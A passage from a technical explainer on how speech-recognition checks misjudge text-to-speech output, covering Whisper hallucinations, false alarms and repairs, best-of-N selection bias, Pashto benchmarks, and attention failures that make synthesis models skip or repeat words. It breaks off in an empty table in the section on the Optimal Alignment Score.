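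To classify the errors, they gave GPT-4o mini the reference and the transcript, without the audio, and had it choose between a hallucination, another kind of error, and no error. Their hallucination error rate is the share of clips in the first category. These are some of the results for Whisper large-v3:

| Audio | WER | Clips with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech (audiobooks) | 2.2% | 0.3% |
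| SPGISpeech (general speech) | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| GLOBE (general speech) | 3.4% | 2.5% |
| Medical conversations | 19.2% | 4.5% |
| US Supreme Court hearings | 18.8% | 15.4% |
| Meetings | 23.4% | 10.1% |
| Air traffic control | 65.3% | 17.6% |
| Adversarial noise | 33.3% | 49.8% |

The rate rose almost in line with how far a collection was from LibriSpeech, with a correlation of 0.91. (Differences in how numbers are written inflate the WER for air traffic control.)

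The classifier, GPT-4o mini, is the weak part of the study. On 500 poor transcripts, two human reviewers agreed 71% of the time, and the classifier agreed with a reviewer 60% of the time. *HALAS* tested the same model on transcripts from Whisper large-v3, again with the reference text supplied. The model caught 62.6% of the hallucinations that people had marked, but only 30.1% of its flags were correct. The percentages in the table are therefore better for comparing conditions than for counting invented sentences.

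### Why word error rate doesn't reveal them

SPGISpeech and GLOBE have the same WER in the table, yet the hallucination rate is six times as high on GLOBE. This is possible because WER counts word errors regardless of type. The clinic's reminder from earlier, "Doctor Patel will see you on January fourth at nine fifteen", has 11 words. If one recogniser writes "Doctor Pastel will seat you on January fourth at nine fifty", and another gets every word right but adds "thanks for watching", each transcript has three errors and a WER of 27.3%.

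Mei and colleagues point out that counting only insertions doesn't separate inventions from other errors, because a transcript that repeats a stuttered word too often also has many insertions. A low WER doesn't rule out an invention either, since Barański and colleagues found hallucinations in transcripts of the earnings calls with a WER as low as 6.25%. Frieske and Shi report that recognisers with similar WERs can differ in how prone they are to hallucinate.

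Hallucinations are even harder to see in a benchmark average. Suppose the recogniser added "thanks for watching" to 1% of the 1,088 English clips in Seed-TTS-Eval. That would add about 33 words to roughly 11,000, or 0.3 percentage points of WER, which is the whole gap between Qwen3-TTS and Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS. The ranking would stay the same if this happened equally often for every speech model, but it could change if one model triggered more hallucinations by leaving longer pauses or noisier endings.

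### What this means for checking synthetic speech

In a 2025 experiment, Barański and colleagues took 80 Common Voice recordings that Whisper large-v3 transcribed correctly and added non-speech sounds before them, after them, or both. The speech stayed the same, so any new words came from the recogniser. With one second of added sound, 0.3% of the transcripts contained a loop or a known stock phrase. The share rose to 11.9% with ten seconds and 44.5% with thirty. Pure silence had nearly as strong an effect as noise.

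Short padding seems fairly harmless for synthetic speech too, although a long stretch of noise after the last word is a large risk. Zolkepli added two seconds of room tone to each end of 6,267 synthetic clips, mostly short phrases. The share of large-v3 transcripts that ran to more than twice the length of the phrase rose only from 0.2% to 0.4%. Zolkepli had filtered the clips with large-v3 itself, which makes the model look better than it would on unfiltered output, but the conclusion about short padding is plausible.

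Some speech models can fail to stop when the text ends and leave a tail of hiss. A transcription model may transcribe that hiss as a fluent sentence. The tester then records that the speech model added words, which is a different fault from failing to stop and has a different cause.

The recogniser can also hide a speech model's error. When Mei and colleagues cut recordings off in mid-sentence, Whisper sometimes added a word or two that seemed to continue the sentence. If the text ends in "nine fifteen", the speech model stops at "nine" and the recogniser adds "fifteen", the truncated clip gets a perfect score. This seems most likely with predictable endings, and nobody has measured how often it happens with synthetic speech.

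### Safeguards and their limits

The usual first defence against invented speech is voice activity detection. A small program marks the stretches of audio that contain a voice, and only those go to the recogniser. How well this works depends heavily on the detector. On speech mixed with other sounds, Barański and colleagues found hallucinations in 21.3% of transcripts without a detector, 12.5% with WebRTC's and 0.2% with Silero. Silero also reduced the word error rate from 104.8% to 8.0%.

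In a fidelity test, the detector can hide errors because it removes the noisy tail before scoring. A speech model that adds ten seconds of hiss after its sentence then appears to make no errors. The detector may also let babble through, because babble resembles a voice. Comparing each clip's length with the length of its text catches many of the tails.

Deleting loops and stock phrases from the transcript also lowers WER, but it is a bad idea here because it can delete mistakes the voice really made, such as saying "on January fourth, on January fourth".

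Recognisers retrained to write nothing when there is no speech have a similar problem. One Malay version of Whisper in Zolkepli's tests wrote words for only 16.7% of the room-tone clips, but it wrote nothing for 58.0% of the clips with repeated speech, so it would often miss the repetitions that a tester is looking for. Zolkepli got better results by also training on clips in which a voice actually says the stock phrases. The best version cut the share of room-tone clips that produced words from 61.9% to 2.4%, while WER on audiobooks rose from 3.5% to 4.1% and errors in other languages increased more. Whisper's own software has settings that reject suspicious transcripts, but vLLM, a program that many companies use to run models, doesn't offer them. A test report should therefore name the software as well as the recogniser.

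A second recogniser helps because an elaborate invention, such as the egg wash, is unlikely to appear in two independent transcripts. But recognisers' errors are not independent, so two that each hallucinate on 1% of clips can't be assumed to do so together on only one clip in 10,000. Thirteen words and phrases, including "thank you" and "okay", were on the hallucination lists of all seven recognisers in *HALAS*, and the standard Whisper versions had especially similar lists. Two transcripts that both end in "thank you" are therefore weak evidence that the voice said it. An audio-language model is not necessarily safer. In *MECAT* (2025), Qwen2.5-Omni 3B reported the words "I'm gonna be a daddy" in a clip without speech, though Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly reported no speech.

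Programs that look for hallucinations directly are not yet good enough to replace people. The best one that *HALAS* tested on Whisper large-v3 found 58.5% of the marked hallucinations, and 53.9% of its detections were correct.

The remaining option is to have people listen to the clips. In *HALAS*, two annotators worked separately on each clip and a third settled disagreements. All three judged the transcript against the audio, not the supplied reference. The first two agreed well (a kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement), though the third still had to mark 14% of the clips as inaudible. Synthetic speech is usually clearer, so listeners should find it easier to judge. But they normally hear only the clips that a recogniser has flagged. If the speech cuts off mid-sentence and the recogniser fills in the missing words, the transcript matches the text and the clip passes unheard. To find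 these errors, listeners also need to hear a random sample of the clips that passed.

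## How the choice of recogniser changes the score

Apart from inventing text, a recogniser can distort a fidelity score in two opposite ways. A false alarm makes the score worse because the recogniser writes the wrong word for one the voice said correctly, such as "Battelle" for a clearly spoken "Patel". In a repair, the voice says a wrong or slurred word but the recogniser writes the expected one, which makes the score better. This happened in the earlier example, where the voice said "Petal" and the recogniser wrote "Patel".

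### A simple model

Let t be the share of words that the voice gets wrong, m the share of those errors that the recogniser repairs, and a the share of correct words that it transcribes wrongly. For substitutions, the measured error rate is then

observed rate = t(1 − m) + (1 − t)a

The first term covers the real errors that reach the transcript, and the second covers the false alarms. The table compares two invented speech systems, with a = 1.5% for both.

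| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate (t) | 1% | 2% |
| Share of errors repaired (m) | 30% | 70% |
| Real errors in the transcript | 0.70% | 0.60% |
| False alarms | 1.49% | 1.47% |
| Observed rate | 2.19% | 2.07% |

System B misreads twice as many words but gets the better score. About 70% of the errors counted against each system are false alarms.

The repair rates could differ this much if the systems make different kinds of mistakes. System A might mispronounce surnames, which are hard to guess from the rest of the sentence, while system B slurs common words in predictable phrases. If both systems had the same m and a, the scores would rank them correctly, but the gap between them would shrink. With m = 70% for both, they would score 1.79% and 2.07%.

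The model leaves out insertions and deletions. It also assumes that all words are equally hard to transcribe and that both voices cause false alarms equally often, though a clearer voice should cause fewer. Even with these simplifications, one score can't determine three unknowns. An observed rate of 2.07% fits a voice that misreads 2% of words, but it also fits one that misreads 0.58% if the recogniser repairs no misreadings.

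### False alarms on rare words

The 1.5% comes from *Measuring the Verifier's Floor* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, 2026), which ran a recogniser called OWSM v3.1 on the original human recordings of 500 LibriSpeech sentences. The recogniser missed 1.5% of common words but 32.9% of very rare ones, which occur less than about once in three million words. On a second collection, FLEURS, it missed 3.2% of common words and 66.7% of very rare ones, although the 66.7% is based on only 60 words.

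Whisper large-v3-turbo and wav2vec 2.0 (an older design from Meta) did little better than OWSM, each missing over 30% of the very rare LibriSpeech words. But 54% of all the words that OWSM missed were transcribed correctly by at least one of them, so the fault was often in OWSM rather than the recording.

Borodin and colleagues then used all three recognisers to check synthetic speech. They left out words that no recogniser could transcribe from the human recording, and counted an error only if all three missed the word in the synthetic version. With one synthetic version per sentence, the error rate of F5-TTS fell from 1.51% with OWSM alone to 0.63% with all three, and that of Kokoro, a small open model, fell from 2.26% to 0.43%. The order of the two systems therefore reverses, but this is only suggestive because they used different voices and the researchers don't compare them.

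Pooling recognisers this way removes false alarms, but it can also hide real errors, because a misread word counts as correct if any one of the three recognisers transcribes it as the intended word. Some false alarms also remain. When the researchers gave each system several attempts at every sentence, 46 errors remained across the two systems. Half of these were spelling variants such as "Bessy" and "Bessie", words that sound alike, or quirks of the text. The researchers had prepared a listening test but had not yet run it.

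### Wrong readings that pass

When a recogniser repairs a misreading, the error is harder to find because the transcript looks right. Luo and Wan (2026), in *ASR-Roundtrip Evaluation Can Mask Context- and Convention-Dependent Reading Errors in Chinese News*, picked 110 passages that a speech model was likely to misread, such as sports scores, aircraft names and technical units. A reviewer listened to each recording and judged the reading before looking at any transcript.

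Xiaomi's MiMo speech model misread 55 of the 110 passages. For 46 of those 55, at least one transcript still had the correct form. For example, the voice read the aircraft name Il-76 as "Il minus seventy-six", but the transcript gave the normal name. Counting any correct transcript is generous because the researchers tried several recognisers and settings. A single default setting produced the correct form in 34 cases, and a stricter one that called for exact words did so in 27. For these passages, m is therefore still between about 50% and 60%. The researchers chose them because they were risky, so m is probably much lower for ordinary text.

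In some of these cases the recogniser made no mistake, because the correct reading and the misreading are written the same way. The voice read a snooker score of 13-11 as a range, for example, but a person would write either reading as "13-11". In other cases, the recogniser used the rest of the sentence to correct the word. Qwen3-ASR, which is built around a language model, wrote the correct form for 19 of the 46 hidden misreadings. When Luo and Wan gave it only the few seconds around the risky words, 12 of those 19 errors appeared in the transcript.

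The researchers repeated the test with a second speech model, CosyVoice, which brought the number of hidden misreadings to 97. Qwen3-ASR wrote the correct form in 40 of them and Paraformer in only 2. Paraformer scores the Chinese half of Seed-TTS-Eval, so repairs of this kind probably affect that half less than if Qwen3-ASR scored it.

### Robust recognisers and literal ones

A recogniser that copes well with bad audio isn't necessarily a better checker. Unlike Whisper, wav2vec 2.0 doesn't use the text it has already transcribed, so its output stays closer to the sound but contains more linguistic mistakes.

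*Too Good to Be True* (De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026) compared several recognisers with 20 people on noisy speech, before and after programs such as NCSN++M and SGMSE+ tried to remove the noise. The table gives the percentage of words transcribed correctly, with a deduction for added words.

| Transcriber | Clean speech | Noisy speech | After NCSN++M | After SGMSE+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1 | 85.6 | 81.2 | 69.0 |
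| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 98.1 | 94.1 | 91.4 | 77.9 |
| Parakeet | 97.0 | 95.0 | 89.8 | 73.4 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 96.1 | 70.2 | 81.1 | 68.5 |
| QuartzNet | 94.6 | 58.2 | 71.2 | 59.7 |

On clean speech, all five are within four points of each other. On noisy speech, NCSN++M makes the words harder for people, Whisper and Parakeet to recognise, but it improves the accuracy of wav2vec 2.0 by 11 points and that of QuartzNet, a small older model, by 13.

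Whisper is the better choice here for predicting how much people will understand. Across the conditions, its accuracy correlated with people's at 0.97, compared with 0.79 for wav2vec 2.0. But it also transcribed noisy speech better than people did, so damaged speech that would confuse a listener can still score well.

People repair slurred words too, so a recogniser that behaves like a person may be the wrong tool for testing verbatim fidelity. A literal recogniser should repair fewer errors but raise more false alarms. People can dismiss false alarms by listening to the flagged clips, but a repaired error never gets flagged. It therefore seems best to run a recogniser of each kind and listen to the clips where their transcripts disagree.

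Another option is to remove the context. In *ASR ensembling for phoneme intelligibility evaluation of speech anonymizers*, Ménestrel, Möller and colleagues (2026) used single words from pairs that differ in one sound, such as "back" and "bag". Listeners, and then 12 recognisers, chose which word of the pair they had been given. Most of the recordings came from four programs that disguise a speaker's voice. The program with the lowest published WER on full sentences (4.31%) had the worst score from listeners, at 70.4%. The one that listeners understood best, at 85.2%, had a WER of 5.90%.

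Across individual recordings of isolated words, all 12 recognisers together accounted for 40% of the variation in listeners' scores, compared with 24% for the best single recogniser. The method works only if the tester can name the likely wrong word in advance, so it can't find unexpected substitutions.

### Picking the best of several recordings

Many speech systems now use a recogniser before anyone scores their output. In best-of-N selection, the system generates N recordings of the same text, a recogniser transcribes them all, and the system keeps the recording whose transcript is closest to the text.

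Choosing the recording whose transcript best matches the text favours correct readings, but it also favours misreadings that the recogniser transcribes as the correct word. Suppose a reminder contains the name "Patel". One recording says "Patel", but the recogniser writes "Battelle". Another says "Petal", and the recogniser writes "Patel". The system keeps the second recording, which is wrong. If the same recogniser then does the scoring, it finds no error, because the system chose that recording for its matching transcript.

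In *Best-of-N TTS Evaluation is Confounded by ASR Family Alignment*, Yu and Kang (2026) measured how much the result depends on the scoring recogniser. They had F5-TTS generate ten recordings for each of 1,127 texts from LibriSpeech-PC, a version of LibriSpeech with punctuation and capitals. For each text, one recogniser selected one of the ten recordings, and three others scored it: Whisper large-v3, a large wav2vec 2.0 model and a large HuBERT model. The selectors included a small wav2vec 2.0 model and Distil-Whisper, a compressed version of Whisper. The table gives WER in percent.

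| How the recording was selected | Scored by Whisper | Scored by wav2vec 2.0 | Scored by HuBERT | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 2.06 | 1.52 | 1.92 | 1.83 |
| Best of 3, wav2vec 2.0 | 1.99 | 1.41 | 1.74 | 1.71 |
| Best of 3, Distil-Whisper | 1.88 | 1.45 | 1.74 | 1.69 |
| Best of 10, wav2vec 2.0 | 1.98 | 1.40 | 1.72 | 1.70 |
| Best of 10, Distil-Whisper | 1.72 | 1.44 | 1.68 | 1.61 |
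| Best of 10, average rank | 1.81 | 1.41 | 1.60 | 1.61 |
| Best of 10, worst rank | 1.80 | 1.40 | 1.62 | 1.61 |

Distil-Whisper is the better selector when Whisper is the scorer, but the small wav2vec 2.0 model is better when wav2vec 2.0 is the scorer. With HuBERT, they tie at three recordings. A paper that reported only one of these columns could therefore recommend either selector, depending on which one it chose to report.

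Yu and Kang also calculated the best possible result with three recordings by selecting the one that each scoring recogniser would score best. With Whisper as the scorer, this reduced the WER from 2.04% to 1.42%. Selecting with Distil-Whisper instead achieved 26.0% of that reduction, and selecting with wav2vec 2.0 achieved only 7.9%. With the large wav2vec 2.0 model as the scorer, the figures were 18.2% and 26.1%. The researchers treat the whole reduction as room for improvement, which is too optimistic because part of it would come from avoiding Whisper's false alarms and keeping its repairs, neither of which makes the speech more faithful.

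Belonging to the same model family doesn't fully explain the results either. A smaller Distil-Whisper model achieved none of the possible reduction when Whisper did the scoring. The measurements also didn't support the researchers' suspicion that related recognisers agree because they represent sound in similar ways. Two Whisper-type models with nearly identical representations tended to disagree about which selection methods were better. The differences are also small, and the statistics are not entirely clear, because the paper gives two p-values for the same improvement from Distil-Whisper with three recordings, 0.030 in one place and below 0.001 in another.

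The last two rows of the table show the researchers' proposed remedy. Distil-Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 each rank the ten recordings. One method keeps the recording with the best average rank, and the other keeps the recording whose worse rank is best. Both methods reduce the mean WER by 12%, from 1.83% to 1.61%. Distil-Whisper alone reaches the same mean, but more of its gain comes from the Whisper column. HuBERT provides the fairest comparison because it belongs to neither selector's family. When HuBERT is the recogniser, the combined methods have lower WERs (1.60% and 1.62%) than Distil-Whisper alone (1.68%). But HuBERT isn't fully independent, because its results elsewhere in the study agreed closely with those of wav2vec 2.0.

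Yu and Kang recommend reporting WER from at least two families of recognisers with separate training histories. This is a sensible minimum, and at least one of the families should not have been used to select the recordings.

If a recogniser can't transcribe a word, generating more recordings won't remove the error. Borodin and colleagues tried generating recordings until OWSM transcribed every word correctly. Among the sentences that never passed, 69% to 80% contained a word that OWSM missed in every synthetic version and in the human recording too. For those sentences, OWSM's transcripts could not show whether the synthetic voice had made a mistake.

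### Filtering the training data with the scorer

The same circularity can begin during training. Antalia-2 Mini is a small Turkish speech model trained entirely on synthetic speech from a much larger one. Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026), in *Antalia-2 Mini*, ran Whisper large-v3 on 917,297 of the training clips and discarded those with a character error rate above 10%. They then used the same version of Whisper to score the finished model, which had a WER of 1.09%.

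A filter like this removes many bad clips, but it also removes correct clips that Whisper can't transcribe and keeps wrong ones whose errors Whisper corrects in its transcript. A model trained on the remaining clips can learn pronunciations that suit Whisper and errors that Whisper doesn't detect, so its score can improve more than its reading does.

Saygili and colleagues acknowledge that the WER may overstate their model's accuracy, by an amount they haven't measured. They also used Whisper's scores to choose settings, which they tuned on the benchmark's own sentences. The filter was incomplete, though, because Whisper checked only 7,500 of another 444,437 short clips. Scoring the model with a recogniser that played no part in its development would give some idea of how much this circularity matters. The same precaution applies when a recogniser provides rewards during training, as in Xiang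 and colleagues' system.

The larger model often garbled the first word of a clip if it began with "ö", and the filter did not catch this fault. According to Whisper's transcripts, only 26% of such first words were right in the clips that passed, compared with 94% for words starting with other capital letters. The transcripts did show the errors, but a wrong first word typically changed only 5 characters in a line of 91, well below the filter's 10% limit. The small model learned the fault, so its developers now have it say a short extra syllable before such words and cut that syllable from the recording.

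Only 4 of the 495 sentences in the benchmark begin with "ö", so the benchmark could hardly have revealed this. The developers found it by checking the starts of clips separately, which is easy to do for any training set.

### Pashto, where general recognisers fail

For English, a tester can choose among many good recognisers. Pashto has 60 to 80 million speakers, but Whisper large-v3 labelled none of the checked synthetic Pashto clips as Pashto. *PashtoTTS-Bench* (Rahman, 2026) tested two Microsoft voices and two modes of an open model, OmniVoice, on 200 texts from FLEURS and 200 from Common Voice. It adds three safeguards to the usual round-trip test.

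Rahman's pashto-asr-v3, a recogniser validated on Pashto, has a word error rate of 34.6% on human recordings from FLEURS. That is low enough for comparing voices but far too high for checking individual words.

Rahman trained pashto-asr-v3 and created a training dataset from Microsoft's Pashto voices, so relying on pashto-asr-v3 alone would be a conflict of interest. As an independent check, the main score comes from omniASR, a general multilingual recogniser that Rahman didn't train.

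The remaining safeguard is a baseline from natural speech, the WER of each recogniser on human recordings. These are the results for FLEURS:

| Speech | WER with omniASR | WER with pashto-asr-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| OmniVoice, automatic voice | 24.1% | 20.4% |
| Microsoft GulNawaz | 32.8% | 26.3% |
| Microsoft Latifa | 35.6% | 27.0% |
| OmniVoice, cloned voice | 45.4% | 41.2% |
| Human recordings | 47.9% | 34.6% |
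| Urdu voice given Pashto text | 90.1% | 77.8% |

Both recognisers rank the four Pashto voices in the same order. They also agree on the order for the Common Voice texts, although there the cloned voice moves up to second place. This agreement is better evidence than a single ranking, but the size of the gaps between voices depends on the recogniser. On Common Voice, the Microsoft voices are 8.2 points apart with omniASR and 1.7 points apart with pashto-asr-v3.

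Rahman included the Urdu voice as a control that should fail. A good score would have meant that the test could not distinguish Pashto from a neighbouring language. Rahman also ran two language-identification programs on the audio. They mostly agreed on FLEURS, but for GulNawaz on Common Voice, one labelled 65% of the clips as Pashto and the other 98%. Rahman leaves such cases unresolved until native speakers have listened to the clips.

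### When to subtract the human score

Subtracting the score on human recordings does not correct for the recogniser's own errors. For the best Pashto voice, it gives 24.1% − 47.9% = −23.8%, an impossible error rate. Rahman's explanation, which also applies to Seed-TTS-Eval, is that clean synthetic audio is easier to transcribe. The false-alarm rate a is therefore much higher for the people than for the voice.

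The problem also occurs in English, on a smaller scale. Yang and colleagues had ten graduate students transcribe human recordings and the output of a speech model called MELLE. For the human recordings, the WER was 1.61% with a recogniser and 1.09% with the students. For MELLE, it was 1.47% with the recogniser and 1.06% with the students. The recogniser therefore added about 0.52 points to the WER for the human recordings and 0.41 to MELLE's. Subtracting the recogniser's WER for the human recordings from its WER for MELLE would again give MELLE a negative error rate.

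Even if the false-alarm rates were equal, subtracting them wouldn't correct for repairs. In the invented example, subtracting the 1.5% false-alarm rate leaves 0.69% for system A and 0.57% for system B. The true rates are 1% and 2%, so the systems are still ranked in the wrong order.

Subtracting the human baseline from the system's score is justified only if the people and the system read the same texts in similar recording conditions, the people made almost no mistakes, and the recogniser repairs few errors. Studio recordings of the speaker whose voice the system imitates come closest to meeting these conditions. Two versions of a system with the same voice and texts can be compared without this step, because the same baseline would be subtracted from both scores.

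Removing individual words is no safer. Borodin and colleagues tried ignoring every word OWSM had missed in the human recording. On those words, the other two recognisers detected errors by F5-TTS 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.2% on the words OWSM had transcribed correctly. The correction therefore removed the words F5-TTS was most likely to get wrong. It also kept many false alarms. The other recognisers could check 30 of the remaining errors, and their transcripts contradicted 16 of them.

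If a and m are known, the model gives the true rate directly:

t = (observed rate − a) / (1 − m − a)

For system B, this is (2.07% − 1.5%) / (1 − 0.7 − 0.015), or 2%. But a and m must be measured on the synthetic speech itself. People would need to listen to words the recogniser marked wrong to find false alarms, and to words it marked right to find repairs.

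## Repeated, skipped and invented speech in synthesis models

An autoregressive speech model has to keep track of which word it is saying, but most current designs have no counter or pointer for this. In the clinic's reminder, an average word takes four or five audio tokens. Before each token, the model must infer from the text and the audio so far whether to continue "January" or start "fourth". *AlignDPO* (2026) attributes skips, repetitions and run-on speech in such models to the lack of an explicit link between text and speech.

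### Attention that jumps or stalls

Models do learn a rough substitute for a pointer. They have many attention heads, each of which weights how much to draw on each earlier token. In *Eliminating Stability Hallucinations in LLM-Based TTS Models via Attention Guidance*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2025) examined CosyVoice 2, which has 24 layers of 14 heads. They found a few heads in the middle layers whose largest weight moves steadily through the text as the speech advances. *Taming Long-form Text-to-Speech* reports such alignment heads in Qwen3-TTS and VoxCPM2 too. The pattern in these heads was the same for different texts and speakers as long as the reading was accurate.

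Synthesis models skip or repeat words when their position in the text doesn't advance correctly. If the position jumps from "on" to "at", the model leaves out "January fourth". If the position stalls while the model keeps generating audio, the extra audio often contains repeated or invented words.

The detector in *Taming Long-form Text-to-Speech* divides the text into equal sections and counts how many audio tokens the model generates while attending to each. It reports a skip when attention passes a section after far fewer tokens than the earlier sections received, and a hallucination when attention stays in one section much longer than usual.

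These breakdowns occur mainly in long texts. The smaller Qwen3-TTS model had a mean WER of 2.7% on call-centre scripts of under 500 words and 16.6% on scripts of 1,500 words or more. Other errors were about as frequent in long scripts as in short ones, so nearly all of the increase came from long skips and hallucinations.

A single bad token can start such an error. Because the model chooses at random among tokens that fit the sound so far, it can pick one that sounds natural but doesn't fit the text, and every later choice builds on it. *Experience-Calibrated Contrastive Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based Text-to-Speech* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the text contributes to each choice by comparing CosyVoice 2's predictions with and without the text. On average, the text raised the log-probability of the chosen token by 1.01 just before the first error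 in a clip, compared with 1.24 just before the preceding correct character. Over the wrong characters as a whole, however, the text had slightly more influence than over the correct ones.

This pattern fits an error that starts when the text has too little influence and continues because the later audio builds on the mistake. But the character that went wrong may have been harder to say than the one before it, and the positions come from a recogniser's approximate timestamps. The researchers found better evidence by changing how tokens were selected to give the text more weight. CosyVoice 2's WER on the English half of Seed-TTS-Eval then fell from 2.98% to 2.08%. The WER of another model, Llasa, fell from 6.83% to 3.03%.

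### Repeated phrases

Speech synthesis models are especially likely to skip or repeat words when the same token occurs several times in the text, according to *Improving Robustness of LLM-based Speech Synthesis by Learning Monotonic Alignment* (Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues, 2024).

Borodin and colleagues separated the effect of repetition from that of sentence length. They wrote sentences such as "The dog was very very very big", with up to 32 copies of one word. Each had a control sentence of the same length, with words such as "quite" and "truly" in place of the copies. With six or more copies, six autoregressive models said the right number of words in 18.2% of the repeated sentences and 94.3% of the controls. They found no clear difference with fewer than six copies, and ordinary text seldom repeats a word six or more times in a row.

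Models also make errors when the repeated words are not next to each other. Four of the models were right 10.4% of the time when a single word was repeated, 47.9% when two words alternated, and 93.1% when a cycle of eight words was repeated. Adding commas or full stops between the repeated words did not help.

The models did not spread their attention evenly over the copies of a repeated word, and more even attention was associated with better counting. When the speech had the wrong number of copies, a simple statistical probe could still partly recover the requested number from the models' internal states. These results don't support a simple version of the explanation that the alignment heads fail to distinguish, for example, the fifth "very" from the sixth. Borodin and colleagues leave open why the models fail to use the information about the requested number.

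Length also matters, but its effect appears in longer texts. Given 128 copies, the models produced a median of 17, and given 128 control words, they produced a median of only 66.5. The call-centre scripts cause long skips at 1,500 words. They contain no deliberate repetition but probably include many stock phrases, so the effects of length and repetition are hard to separate.

Repetition is also difficult for the recogniser. Borodin and colleagues joined recordings of a single word or phrase to make clips with a known number of copies. Of the 108 clips with four or more copies, Whisper large-v3 returned no transcript for 60, and its median count for the other 48 was a quarter of the true one. A wav2vec 2.0 model's median count was correct. On the speech models' output, the two recognisers found nearly the same gap between repeated and control sentences, so Whisper's fault doesn't always affect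 the result. A tester who expects loops should still use a recogniser like wav2vec 2.0 alongside Whisper.

### Missing the end

Some autoregressive models signal the end of speech with a stop token among the audio tokens, while others have a separate output for the probability that the speech has ended. *GEPARD* (Pavlov, Abdurazakov and Bakashov, 2026) uses a separate output. Only about one audio frame in 150 in its training data is a final one, so a model that always predicts "continue" is right more than 99% of the time. Without a correction, the model learned to do this, and its stop probability never became high enough to end the speech. The final frames are therefore given 25 times as much weight in training.

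According to Pavlov and colleagues, autoregressive models also tend to run on without end or skip words when the text has only one or two words. They address this by repeating the text in the model's input. Voice agents often say only "yes" or "thank you", but a test set of full sentences would miss this failure.

### Tying the audio to the text

*A Survey on Neural Speech Synthesis* (2021) describes the ideal alignment between text and speech as local, monotonic and complete. Each sound should depend on a small part of the text, the position in the text should never move backwards, and the speech should cover the whole text.

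Some designs force the model to follow the text in order. *VALL-E R* (2024) describes monotonic attention, in which the position moves forward by at most one text token at each step, so the model can't skip a token or return to an earlier one. However, the model attends to only one token at a time and loses the wider context. Wang and colleagues add that such hard limits tend to make speech less natural.

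Looser constraints don't prevent all of these errors. Location-sensitive attention takes the previous position into account but still allows the model to move backward through the text. In *Continuous Autoregressive Modeling with Stochastic Monotonic Alignment for Speech Synthesis* (2025), unconstrained attention made some clips unintelligible. Location-sensitive attention did better but still often repeated words. Neekhara and colleagues use training to encourage forward movement without requiring it.

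Developers can also constrain a trained model by blocking its alignment heads from attending to the wrong part of the text. *Taming Long-form Text-to-Speech* compares applying this constraint throughout generation with applying it only after the detector finds a failure. When the detector finds one, the model goes back to where the failure began and regenerates that stretch under the constraint. The table gives the WER of the smaller Qwen3-TTS model for the worst of ten attempts at each text.

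| Length of text | No constraint | Constant constraint | Constraint only after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 words | 5.4% | 6.0% | 5.4% |
| 500–1,000 words | 6.5% | 9.3% | 3.9% |
| 1,000–1,500 words | 11.2% | 6.0% | 3.3% |
| 1,500 words or more | 35.2% | 11.5% | 3.4% |

The constant constraint helps with long texts but damages readings of shorter ones that were correct without it. The temporary constraint avoids this damage, at least for Qwen3-TTS. For VoxCPM2, the temporary constraint only reduced the worst-case WER on texts of 1,300 words or more from 35.0% to 32.3%, so returning to the right position is not always enough.

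Another approach is to predict how long each piece of text should last. VITS, an older model that generates the whole utterance at once, does this for every text token. In Borodin and colleagues' test, it was the only model that did not do worse on repeated words, getting 65.6% of the sentences with repeated words right and 58.9% of the controls. It still got many sentences wrong, so predicting a duration for every token doesn't guarantee that each word will be recognisable.

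F5-TTS has only a total duration for the utterance, and it got 25.6% of the repeated sentences and 85.6% of the controls right. Supplying the correct total raised its accuracy from 43.3% to 76.7% on sentences with fewer than 12 copies, but accuracy stayed at 16.7% on those with 12 or more.

On ordinary text, generating the whole utterance at once seems to work better than these results suggest. *RVCBench* (Liao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 voice-cloning models on sentences from LibriTTS, a collection of audiobook recordings. The three whole-utterance models had WERs of 5% to 6%, the four autoregressive models 17% to 88%, and the four hybrids 9% to 23%. The models also differ in size and training data, so the design may account for only part of the gap.

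TADA, a model from Hume AI, remains autoregressive but generates one audio vector per text token at each step, along with that token's timing. Dang, Rao and colleagues (2026) argue in *TADA* that this nearly eliminates skipped and inserted content. Each step moves to the next token, so the model can't stay on one token for dozens of steps.

Having one vector per token doesn't ensure that each vector contains the right sounds. The vector for "fifteen" can still sound like "fifty", and the alignment doesn't prevent the model from reading "1/4" as "one quarter". The smaller TADA model had a CER of 0.73% on Seed-TTS-Eval, while IndexTTS2, which lacks this one-to-one design, had 0.31%. Dang and colleagues also found that TADA's voice sometimes drifted from the target speaker's in long passages.

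### Counting badly failed clips

Dang and colleagues support TADA's reliability mainly by counting clips with a character error rate above 15%, which they treat as hallucinations. They used a Parakeet recogniser rather than Whisper, whose own hallucinations would have distorted the results.

| Model | Clips with a CER above 15% |
|---|---|
| TADA | 0 |
| VibeVoice 1.5B | 17 |
| Higgs Audio v2 | 24 |
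| FireRedTTS-2 | 41 |

FireRedTTS-2 and TADA had similar average CERs on Seed-TTS-Eval (0.81% and 0.73%), but FireRedTTS-2 produced many more badly failed clips. Dang and colleagues don't state whether they counted failures only in that benchmark's 1,088 clips or also in the 1,002 they took from LibriTTS, so FireRedTTS-2's rate of badly failed clips is either 3.8% or 2.0%.

Words can be missing even when the failure count is zero. The clinic's reminder has 49 letters when written out in words, so leaving out "fifteen" removes seven letters and gives a CER of 14.3%, just under the limit. An added "not" changes only three letters. In a longer sentence, more words could be missing without the clip counting as a failure. The threshold is useful for finding loops, long skips and babble, but a clip that passes may still give the patient the wrong time.

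### The Optimal Alignment Score

Wang and colleagues measure the alignment itself, without a transcript. Let A(i, j) be the attention weight that audio token i gives to text token j. Their method looks for the path through these weights with the highest total. The path assigns one text token to each audio token, and at each step it either stays on the same text token or moves to the next. A program finds it with the Viterbi algorithm, which fills in a grid in much the same way as the calculation of word errors:

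best(i, j) = A(i, j) + max[ best(i−1, j−1), best(i−1, j) ]

If P(i) is the text token that the best path assigns to audio token i, the Optimal Alignment Score (OAS) is the share of the total attention that lies on the path:

OAS = Σᵢ A(i, P(i)) / Σᵢ Σⱼ A(i, j)

The invented examples below use the text "at nine fifteen" and six audio tokens, each of which gives all its attention to one word.

| Reading | Word that each audio token attends to | Weight on the best path | OAS |
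|---|---|---|---|
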